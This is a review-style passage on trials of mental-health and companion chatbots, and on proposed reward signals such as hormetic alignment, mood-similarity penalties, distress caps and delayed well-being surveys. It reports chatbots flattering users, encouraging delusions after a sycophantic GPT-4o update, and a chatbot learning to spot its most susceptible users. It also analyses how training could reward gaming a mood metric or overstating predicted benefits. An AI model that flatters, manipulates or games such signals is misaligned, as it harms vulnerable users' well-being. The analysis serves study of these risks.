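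In their trial, Michael Heinz and colleagues gave people Therabot for four weeks and assessed them again at eight weeks. By then, depression scores had fallen by an average of 7.9 points on a 27-point scale among people with Therabot, and by 4.2 points among the 104 people on the waiting list. The difference of 3.7 points is a substantial benefit that lasted beyond the treatment period, but it is much smaller than the 7.9-point fall in the Therabot group. Landes, in *Therabot Trial Demonstrates Promising Mental Health Benefits in First AI Therapy Study*, reports a fall in depression symptoms of up to 51 per cent, which includes improvement that would probably have happened without Therabot.

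Other chatbots have done less well, and their benefits may fade. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 18 trials with 3,477 participants. Chatbots reduced depression by 0.26 standard deviations, which would make the average user less depressed than about 60 per cent of people in the comparison groups. They reduced anxiety by 0.19 standard deviations. The benefits were largest at about eight weeks, but three months later there was no substantial effect on either condition. Those trials came before Therabot's, which did not follow people long enough to show whether its benefit lasts.

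In a newer trial, a chatbot improved people's lives a little without lowering their distress. Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, randomly gave some of 486 American students access to an app called Flourish for six weeks. Its chatbot asks how the student feels and then suggests something to do, such as complimenting someone or going for a walk. By the end, students with the app had more positive feelings than the others (by 0.33 standard deviations) and a stronger sense of belonging, and their loneliness had fallen faster. Negative affect, depression and anxiety did not differ between the groups, so a university that judged the app by a distress score would have found no reason to keep it.

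Some of this benefit may come from students knowing they were getting help, because the other students got no app. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes Flourish, and a third owns shares in it. Company employees also helped conduct *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which followed 299 adults with at least moderate symptoms. Their depression fell by an average of 0.93 standard deviations in ten weeks, although 57 per cent belonged to a group whose symptoms did not respond. The study also had no comparison group. People often start treatment when they feel especially bad, and those on Therabot's waiting list show how much people can improve without it.

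Supportive language may be part of what helps. *Conversational AI Agents for Mental Well-Being* (2025) describes a trial with 60 Afghan women in three groups. One group talked to GPT-4 instructed to be an empathetic, non-judgmental listener, one talked to ordinary GPT-4, and one was put on a waiting list. Anxiety and depression fell most in the group that used the supportive version. With about 20 women in each group, the result needs repeating, but it is a reason not to treat every comforting reply as dishonest. Someone who can't reach a therapist may have nobody to talk to except a chatbot.

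### Lonely people and their chatbots

Companion chatbots are programs that act as a friend or partner. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) cites experiments in which talking to one temporarily reduced loneliness, particularly when people felt heard. It also cites research on longer use, in which people turned to a companion because they were lonely and then drifted further from their offline relationships.

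Trials lasting a few weeks mostly find that chatbots neither increase nor reduce loneliness much. In a two-week trial described in the University of British Columbia's news release *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), researchers randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to text another new student, chat with a supportive AI "friend" or write one sentence in a journal each day. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, by about 9 per cent according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

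Lila Metko writes in a summary of the research that the chatbot did reduce negative affect. If the university had tracked only how bad students felt, the chatbot would have looked like a success, although its users were still as lonely as the students with journals. Metko adds that after the experiment, students with human partners were more than twice as likely to keep in touch with them as chatbot users were to keep talking to the chatbot.

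*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarizes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. Four weeks later, the word games were more habit-forming than the companion.

Studies that assign people chatbots at random may understate how much chatbots help those who seek them out. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) finds an advantage for AI support only among people who choose it. A student assigned an AI friend may get little from it if they would never confide in a machine, but more if they find that easier than confiding in a roommate.

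When people decide for themselves how much to use a chatbot, it is hard to tell cause from effect. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a four-week trial by researchers at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT. The team randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended topics. Those who used it most each day ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable. But the team did not assign the amount of use, so lonely people may have talked to it more. Everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so it can't show whether they would have been better off without one.

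*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports that the effects of the voice versions depended on how people felt at the start and how long they used them. It also analyzes more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations and finds that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional ones. An average over all users could therefore hide a large benefit or a large harm to those few. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained AI companionship to lower well-being through less contact with people. This fits the pattern among heavy users in the trial, but the link alone does not establish whether the companionship or the lower well-being came first.

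In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and blocked more than 30 assistants in participants' browsers. The two-week group became slightly less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.10 standard deviations, which would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 46th percentile for loneliness. They also saw more people in person. Two weeks after the break, the gap in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations, although nearly 30 per cent of participants did not answer that survey.

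Most of these people had been using ChatGPT for work and information, not for comfort. During the break, some of them asked friends or colleagues the questions they would have put to the chatbot. Their emotional state did not change, so measuring their distress before and during the break would not have shown what they had been missing. The effect is small, and people who knew they were taking a break from AI may have made a special effort to go out. The effect also did not depend on how many minutes a day someone had been using AI, which is odd if AI was replacing time with other people. It was larger, though, among people who had had an account for longer.

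### Better moods and an unchanged month

Two large trials measured both how people felt after each conversation and how they were doing weeks later. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The team adjusted the chatbot's internal signals to set how strongly it sought a relationship. Its manner ranged from cold and formal to one in which it joked, expressed simulated emotions and behaved as though it had a stake in the user's life.

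The relationship-seeking versions left people in a better mood than the cold ones, by 2.5 points on a 100-point scale, but this advantage shrank as the weeks passed. At first, people also found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the 20th conversation the difference was only 4 points. Yet people were sadder when conversations with the relationship-seeking versions ended, and this sadness increased over the month. For about every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a cold one, one more person liked the chatbot less over time while becoming sadder to part from it.

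Despite the better moods, there was no detectable difference in emotional health between users of the two kinds of chatbot at the end of the month, on a scale that combined depression, anxiety and general well-being. The estimated difference was 0.00 standard deviations (confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05), which rules out all but a tiny average effect. People who had discussed emotional topics ended up very slightly worse off (by 0.06 standard deviations) than people who had discussed politics.

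Attachment and appeal both peaked at about half of the maximum relationship-seeking strength, and people found the most effusive version less engaging. The typical model released in 2025 was at a little over a quarter of the maximum. A developer who wants people to keep coming back therefore has a reason to make chatbots somewhat friendlier, whether or not this improves users' well-being.

Ibrahim and colleagues varied how agreeable a chatbot was instead of how friendly it was. They randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to an agreeable, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it over three weeks about possibly unwise things they had done or were considering, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. People with the agreeable chatbot felt better after their conversations and felt more understood. But their general mood over the three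 weeks was no better than that of people with the other chatbots.

People who used the agreeable chatbot were also a little less satisfied with their social lives, at 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70 for people who used the neutral one. They spent as much time with others as before, and the difference seems to come from comparing other people with the chatbot. People who used the neutral chatbot felt 0.56 points better understood by other people than by the chatbot, but with the agreeable one this gap was only 0.13 points. A husband who is tired after work and asks awkward questions may seem less understanding to someone who has just spent half an hour with a chatbot that agrees with everything.

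A fifth of a point is a small loss, and the team had planned this measure only as exploratory. Three weeks may also be too short to show whether the loss grows or people get used to the chatbot. But the people in the trial seemed unlikely to avoid the agreeable chatbot on their own. When 500 others tried all three kinds without knowing which was which, 55 per cent wanted to continue with the agreeable one, mostly because they felt it understood them best or was easiest to talk to.

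### Reports of delusions

The most alarming accounts concern people who came to believe, with a chatbot's encouragement, that they had made a world-changing discovery or were the target of a plot. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the GPT-4o update was a response to a New York Times article about users whose conversations sent them "spiraling". These reports deserve to be taken seriously, because someone who is losing touch with reality will struggle to notice that a chatbot agrees too readily, and the results can be disastrous. But the reports can't show how common the harm is, or whether a particular person would have become ill without the chatbot. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a commentary that collects such anecdotes, says its author would love to know how often this happens.

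Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied 3,600 Reddit posts and their comments about chatbots that agree too much. They estimate that about 0.26 per cent of users in these discussions worried about chatbots inflating people's self-importance. We can't infer the rate among ordinary users from this figure, because the team searched for complaints about flattery and counted by keywords. One person with health anxiety described asking a chatbot for statistics about illnesses, getting them without question and becoming more anxious, much as reassurance kept Roberto's fears going. But people dealing with trauma or isolation also wrote that they sought affirming replies because they found them comforting.

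## Proposals for reward signals that do not simply push distress down

People can enjoy every chat with a chatbot and be no better off a month later, but developers still need a signal to train it on. Dropping the emotion score isn't enough, because approval ratings reward much the same replies. Several teams have therefore proposed reward signals that leave more room for useful discomfort, or that at least account for effects beyond the next reply. None has tested its proposal on people, so the best check for now is to work through the proposals' arithmetic and apply them to familiar cases.

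### Limiting how often a pleasant thing happens

The most detailed proposal is based on the upside-down U curve of hormesis. In *A Hormetic Approach to the Value-Loading Problem*, Henry et al. (2025) describe "hormetic alignment", in which an AI system repeats a behavior only as often as the repetition benefits people. They derive the curve from opponent-process theory, which the psychologists Richard Solomon and John Corbit put forward in the 1970s. According to this theory, a strong feeling sets off a weaker but longer one in the opposite direction. Eating a sweet gives a quick lift, followed by a mild slump that outlasts it. The theory also covers the reverse, as when a novice parachutist is terrified in the air and elated on the ground.

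When someone eats a sweet every few hours, each slump fades before the next begins, but if they eat one every five minutes, the slumps overlap and add up. The lifts add up less because they are shorter. Past a certain rate, the person feels worse than if they had eaten nothing.

The team applies this to a well-known thought experiment in which an AI system with orders to make paperclips turns the whole world into paperclips. In their version, the system serves an office of ten people who need roughly one clip an hour. If it makes f clips a minute at a steady rate, the model gives

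net feeling = A² / (1 + A²) − 3B² / (12.4² + B²)

where A = 50f is the accumulated lift and B = 250f is the accumulated slump. B is five times as large as A because slumps fade five times more slowly. However many clips the system makes, the lift term never exceeds 1, while the slump term can approach 3.

| Clips per hour | Lift | Slump | Net feeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
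| 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| 1.5 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.00 |
| 2.4 | 0.80 | 1.18 | −0.38 |

The most beneficial rate is at the top of the curve, about 0.015 clips a minute, or 0.9 an hour. The team counts rates as safe up to the point where the curve returns to zero, about 0.025 a minute, or 1.5 an hour. (The paper prints 9.2 where the formula above has 12.4. I used 12.4 because it appears in the paper's other example and reproduces the published rates, while 9.2 would put the limit near 0.5 clips an hour.) In the other example, the office suddenly needs a batch of five clips. The benefit peaks at five clips and is gone by 12.

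Calling the upper rate safe overstates its safety, because each increase between 0.9 and 1.5 clips an hour makes people feel worse than they did at the lower rate. At 1.5, the clips do no good at all.

The team also chose the target of 0.015 in advance and adjusted one setting until the peak landed there, so the model doesn't show how many clips the office needs. Setting a target is easy for paperclips, but to limit a chatbot's reassurance in the same way, someone would have to measure how long the lift and the slump last in many different people. Henry's team acknowledges that researchers have done little such work, and suggests collecting the data with short surveys repeated through the day. Measurements would also have to run long enough to include the slumps. The lifts come first, so a simulation that stops early makes any behavior look better.

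With good measurements, the method might suit reassurance quite well. Reassurance gave Roberto only brief relief, so limiting how often a chatbot could reassure him would probably have been better than no limit. But the method restricts only repetition, so it would allow a single convincing lie to a dying patient. It also measures welfare in units of pleasure and pain, which the team accepts is incomplete.

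Hormetic alignment's most serious weakness is how it handles useful hardship. If doing something once brings more displeasure than pleasure overall, the paper treats it as undesirable at any frequency. One session of exposure therapy often fits that description, even when eight sessions would free the patient from a phobia. Despite its name, hormetic alignment would therefore limit comfort but never permit a beneficial stressor. Solomon and Corbit's theory allows for bad feelings that lead to good ones, but the team did not simulate any.

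### Penalizing a reply for sharing the user's mood

A proposal for children and teenagers aims at the chatbot's tone. Jiao, Murali and Afroogh (2026), in *AI Empathy Erodes Cognitive Autonomy in Younger Users*, argue that a chatbot that echoes a teenager's panic makes the panic seem justified. They would use a program that measures the mood of a text to compare the user's message with the reply, and would train the chatbot on

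reward = helpfulness − 0.1 × (similarity − 0.3)

with no penalty when the similarity is 0.3 or less. Similarity can be at most 1, which means that the two moods match exactly.

Suppose a girl writes that everyone at school hates her and she can't go back. One reply agrees that it sounds unbearable and that nobody could face those people again. Raters give it 0.80 for helpfulness, and the similarity between its mood and hers is 0.9, so its reward is 0.80 − 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.74. Another reply asks what happened today and whether anyone was kind to her. Raters give it 0.76 for helpfulness, and the similarity is 0.4, so its reward is 0.76 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.75, slightly more than the first.

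The moods and ratings here are invented. Jiao and colleagues describe their values of 0.1 and 0.3 as a theoretical baseline. With those values, the penalty cannot exceed 0.07. If the raters had given the second reply 0.70, the chatbot would have learned to give the first one. Developers could raise the weight, but the penalties that Zhang and colleagues tried were unstable.

The formula at least does not reward hostility, because a reply gets no extra reward for moving below 0.3. But it penalizes mirroring rather than relief, so a breezy reply that blames the other girls and recommends staying at home might escape the penalty, although it endorses her view and helps her avoid school. A gentle, sad reply to a boy whose dog has died would lose points. Cheng and colleagues' experiments also suggest that tone is the wrong target, since agreement made people less willing to apologize whether the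 reply was warm or machine-like.

Two other parts of the proposal address the problem more directly. A second AI model would rank replies higher if they separate feelings from facts and encourage young people to solve problems themselves. A classifier would also estimate how agitated the user is, and above some threshold, the chatbot would stop using affectionate language and offering unconditional validation. The chatbot would therefore be coldest when the user was most upset and a crisis most likely. Jiao and colleagues recognize that the chatbot might respond insensitively to trauma or self-harm, and want strict overrides for emergencies.

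They plan to have experts judge 500 pairs of replies, then to use simulated users, and only then to involve adolescents, but they report no results from any of these steps. The evidence for the claim in their title is also weak. Their main figure is a correlation between AI use and lower critical thinking scores in 666 people, which doesn't concern empathy, and the causation could run in either direction.

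### A cap on distress and a bonus for recovery

Another way to stop a program from minimizing distress is to set an upper limit and leave it free below that. Keerthana and Gupta (2025), in *Towards Emotionally Intelligent and Responsible Reinforcement Learning*, propose this for apps that support people with mental illness or addiction. Their program receives an estimate of the user's emotional state along with the user's history. Its reward adds a score for engagement and a score for emotional fit, and subtracts a penalty for safety violations. Separately, the program keeps a running total of emotional and ethical costs, such as distress or insensitive suggestions, and the expected total must not exceed a limit, d. After each round of training, the weight on these costs changes:

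new weight = old weight + step size × (cost − d)

The weight on distress rises while the program is over the limit and falls while it is under, so a program that stays well below the limit eventually faces no penalty for a little more distress. In the ten-week model of demands and capacity, shelter caused no distress, matched challenge caused 10 units and overload caused 20. A limit of 12 would rule out overload but let the helper choose either shelter or matched challenge.

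However, the limit gives the program no reason to challenge people rather than shelter them. That reason has to come from the main reward, which here is largely engagement, so the program would favor whichever policy kept the person using the app. The limit also applies to an average. If nine users score 5 and one scores 55, the average is 10, which is within a limit of 12. To prevent this, a designer would need to add a limit for each person.

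Keerthana and Gupta propose counting an action as emotionally fitting when its emotional direction matches the user's. Jiao and colleagues want to penalize something close to this. Keerthana and Gupta outline a simulation that could test their design but report no results from it.

In *Causally-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Emotion-Aware Social Media Recommendation*, Jain, Pitsko and colleagues (2025) simulated 1,000 users watching short videos for 30 days. Their system normally recommends whatever a user is most likely to watch, but after three days in a row of negative or flat mood, a reinforcement learning program takes over. Its reward combines engagement, a bonus of 1 whenever the user's mood goes from negative to neutral or positive, and credit for changes in behavior that a statistical model links to better moods. The average number of days in a negative mood fell from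 5.22 to 2.14, while engagement fell by only 2.25 per cent.

These figures are much less impressive than they look, because the system infers mood from engagement. It treats a lot of scrolling with little watching as stress, and a burst of likes and shares as excitement. A program can therefore reduce a user's measured stress by getting them to watch more videos, whether or not they feel better. When Jain and colleagues removed the mood bonus, negative days rose only from 14.98 to 15.45, and recovery took slightly less time (7.74 days instead of 7.82). They don't explain why the full system left users with 2.14 negative days in one comparison and 14.98 in the other.

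The bonus is also risky because it rewards improvement in mood rather than good mood. The program gets five bonuses for a user whose mood drops and recovers five times, but none for a user who is content all month. A more capable program could learn to let users' moods drop. This one apparently didn't, since mood swings became rarer in the simulation.

### Asking people weeks later

The proposals that depart furthest from current practice would measure how people are doing after the conversation ends. In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) use the term "alignment myopia" for training based only on what users like in the moment. They warn that measuring over a longer period isn't enough by itself. Recommendation companies have already moved from counting clicks to measuring "long-term value", but most measure it by whether people keep coming back, which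 people with a compulsive habit also do.

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want every chatbot provider to offer at least one opt-in mode that developers train and test for long-term well-being. Days or weeks after a conversation, the provider would ask willing users whether they regretted a decision or had made progress towards their goals. Studies of the mode could add established questionnaires on life satisfaction. Ordinary training would remain the default for coding, summaries and similar tasks.

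One example is someone who keeps asking a chatbot what a vague message from a possible partner means. "They're probably just busy" may be a reasonable answer each time. But after weeks of such answers, the person has put off admitting that the possible partner isn't interested, and rating each reply separately would not have caught the problem.

Users' answers to a later follow-up are hard to train on because one answer has to account for dozens of replies. Anderson and colleagues suggest training another model to predict the outcome partway through. Suppose it first predicts that a user will rate their satisfaction with a decision at 50 out of 100. A flattering reply raises the prediction to 60, so the chatbot receives +10. The next reply lowers it to 55, for −5. Three weeks later the user's actual rating is 40, and the chatbot receives the remaining −15, which cancels what was left of the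 reward for flattery. The total is −10, the difference between the first prediction and the actual rating.

This works only if developers eventually collect the real results. A developer who relied on the predictions without following up would be training the chatbot to get high predicted scores, and Goodhart's law would apply as before. Cheaper methods have a similar weakness. Developers could score each reply for features that psychologists associate with well-being, such as helping the user tolerate uncertainty, but someone would first have to show that those features lead to better lives.

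### Which of them would send her back to the supermarket?

The table sets out what each proposal measures and how far anyone has tested it.

| Proposal | What it measures | Over what period | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hormetic alignment | Modeled pleasure and displeasure from repeating a behavior | A steady rate without end, or one batch | Simulation, no people |
| Similarity penalty | Helpfulness, and how closely a reply matches the user's mood | One reply | None |
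| Responsible reinforcement learning | Engagement, emotional fit, safety and total emotional cost | A series of interactions of no fixed length | None |
| Emotion-aware recommender | Engagement, and mood inferred from engagement | 30 days | Simulated users, no people |
| Well-being mode | Regret, progress towards goals, life satisfaction | Days or weeks afterwards | None |

The woman who panicked in supermarkets is a good test of these proposals because treatment raised her distress for several weeks before it helped. Hormetic alignment would rule out the first session. The similarity penalty would let a chatbot calmly advise her to order her groceries online. A bonus for recovery would be worse, since her mood improves every time she flees the shop, and the program would learn to favor escape, as she did. A high enough limit on total distress would permit the treatment. Only a follow-up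 question about whether she can now shop alone would reward a program for recommending treatment.

So these proposals rely mainly on delayed outcomes, and the other design choices mainly protect against the ways those outcomes can fail as a signal. A limit on distress keeps a program from allowing too much suffering now for a benefit later. Using several measures makes it harder for a program to score well by distorting one of them, and may catch benefits that a distress score misses, such as the stronger sense of belonging among students who used Flourish. But someone still has to decide how much each measure counts, which brings back the problem of wrong weights.

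Such a system can still use distress scores as warnings. Anderson and colleagues would have the chatbot watch for rising distress, lost sleep or repeated requests for reassurance. It would then slow down, mention the pattern and ask whether the user wants a different kind of help, before suggesting outside support if necessary. Nesse's rule for alarms favors asking early because an unnecessary question does little harm. If annoying the user with such a question counts as 1 unit of harm and missing a crisis counts as 500, the chatbot should ask whenever the chance of a crisis is above 1 in 500.

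Timing affects what a warning sign means. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) compares a user who mentions depressive thoughts ten times in one conversation with a user who mentions them once a week for ten weeks. The first may be exploring a subject, while the second may be in lasting trouble, but a program that counts words would barely distinguish them. A developer also has to avoid rewarding the chatbot for fewer warning signs, because it could reduce them by steering users away from the subject.

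### Late answers and private lives

Follow-up surveys would be slow and incomplete. Researchers need roughly 1,600 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between two versions of a chatbot. That is about the size of the change in loneliness when people gave up AI for two weeks. A company with hundreds of millions of users can find that many people, but it can't make them answer. If people who are doing badly ignore the survey, the company could fail to detect that a version is harmful.

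Even complete answers wouldn't show which reply made the difference, because, as Denton and colleagues point out, many other things influence users' lives. A company can deal with this by randomly assigning people to different versions when it compares whole chatbots, but not when it wants to know whether one remark in March led to a reconciliation in April. So for now, delayed outcomes are more practical for deciding which version to release than for training every reply.

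Some researchers hope to avoid surveys by having a model estimate people's states from their writing. Mitchell and colleagues support work on this but warn that such estimates are weak and depend on context. They also warn that someone who doesn't mention a symptom may still have it. A chatbot trained on such estimates could also improve them by changing only what people write about how they feel.

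Tracking users' wellbeing over time also puts their privacy at risk. A system that records a user's lost sleep and growing isolation holds information that could do great harm if it leaked or reached an employer. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people be able to revise their consent during a study, and that researchers use methods that hide individual conversations. Anderson and colleagues want follow-ups to be voluntary and to collect as little as possible. They argue that companies already shape people's long-term behavior by training for engagement, without checking the results. This is a fair objection to the view that current practice is neutral, but it doesn't make the extra records safe. Williams and colleagues trained a chatbot that learned to identify its most susceptible users from a few background details, and months of notes on someone's moods would supply many more.

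### Who decides that the distress is worth it?

All of these designs except a pure limit require somebody to decide what counts as a good outcome, so they can be accused of paternalism, meaning interference with people's choices for their own good. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) respond by separating "consented guidance", where users ask a system to help them live up to goals they have set themselves, from "technocratic imposition", where a company or government sets the goals for them. They think that people who simply want a system that follows instructions should be able to have one.

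Anderson and colleagues propose letting users choose between a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks problems through with them, and a coach that challenges them. The coach would briefly explain any disagreement by referring to the user's goals or the evidence, and the user could always overrule it or switch roles. They concede that the wording and default settings would still influence what people choose.

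Letting users choose doesn't solve every problem. A man may pick the coach on Sunday and beg for comfort on Wednesday after a bad day at work. It seems reasonable to comfort him then and ask at a calmer moment whether he still wants the coach. The people who most need a candid chatbot may never choose one, since most people in Ibrahim and colleagues' blind comparison preferred the agreeable one. Children might not get a choice, because Jiao and colleagues want regulators to require their design for minors. That would impose an untested treatment on the users least able to refuse it.

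The most worrying possibility is that a system allowed to cause distress for later benefits learns to overstate those benefits. Suppose a harsh reply causes 3 units of distress and is predicted to prevent 5 units later. The reply scores +2, but if it prevents only 1 unit, the person ends up 2 units worse off. Such errors won't cancel out, because training favors replies whose benefits the predictor overestimates. The surveys of lifetime adversity found small or no benefits, which is another reason to be suspicious of large predicted ones.

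Jiao and colleagues propose treating cognitive challenge as a reward signal in its own right, which comes close to rewarding distress itself. A chatbot rewarded for challenging people would have an incentive to do so whether or not it helped them, like a coach paid for how hard an athlete trains. It is safer to give no credit for distress and to count a later benefit only after someone has measured it.

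A person can also guard against false promises by asking for a prediction as specific as the one Roberto made before his exposure exercise. A chatbot that recommends a hard conversation or a frightening bus ride could state what should get easier and by what date, so that the user can stop if it doesn't.
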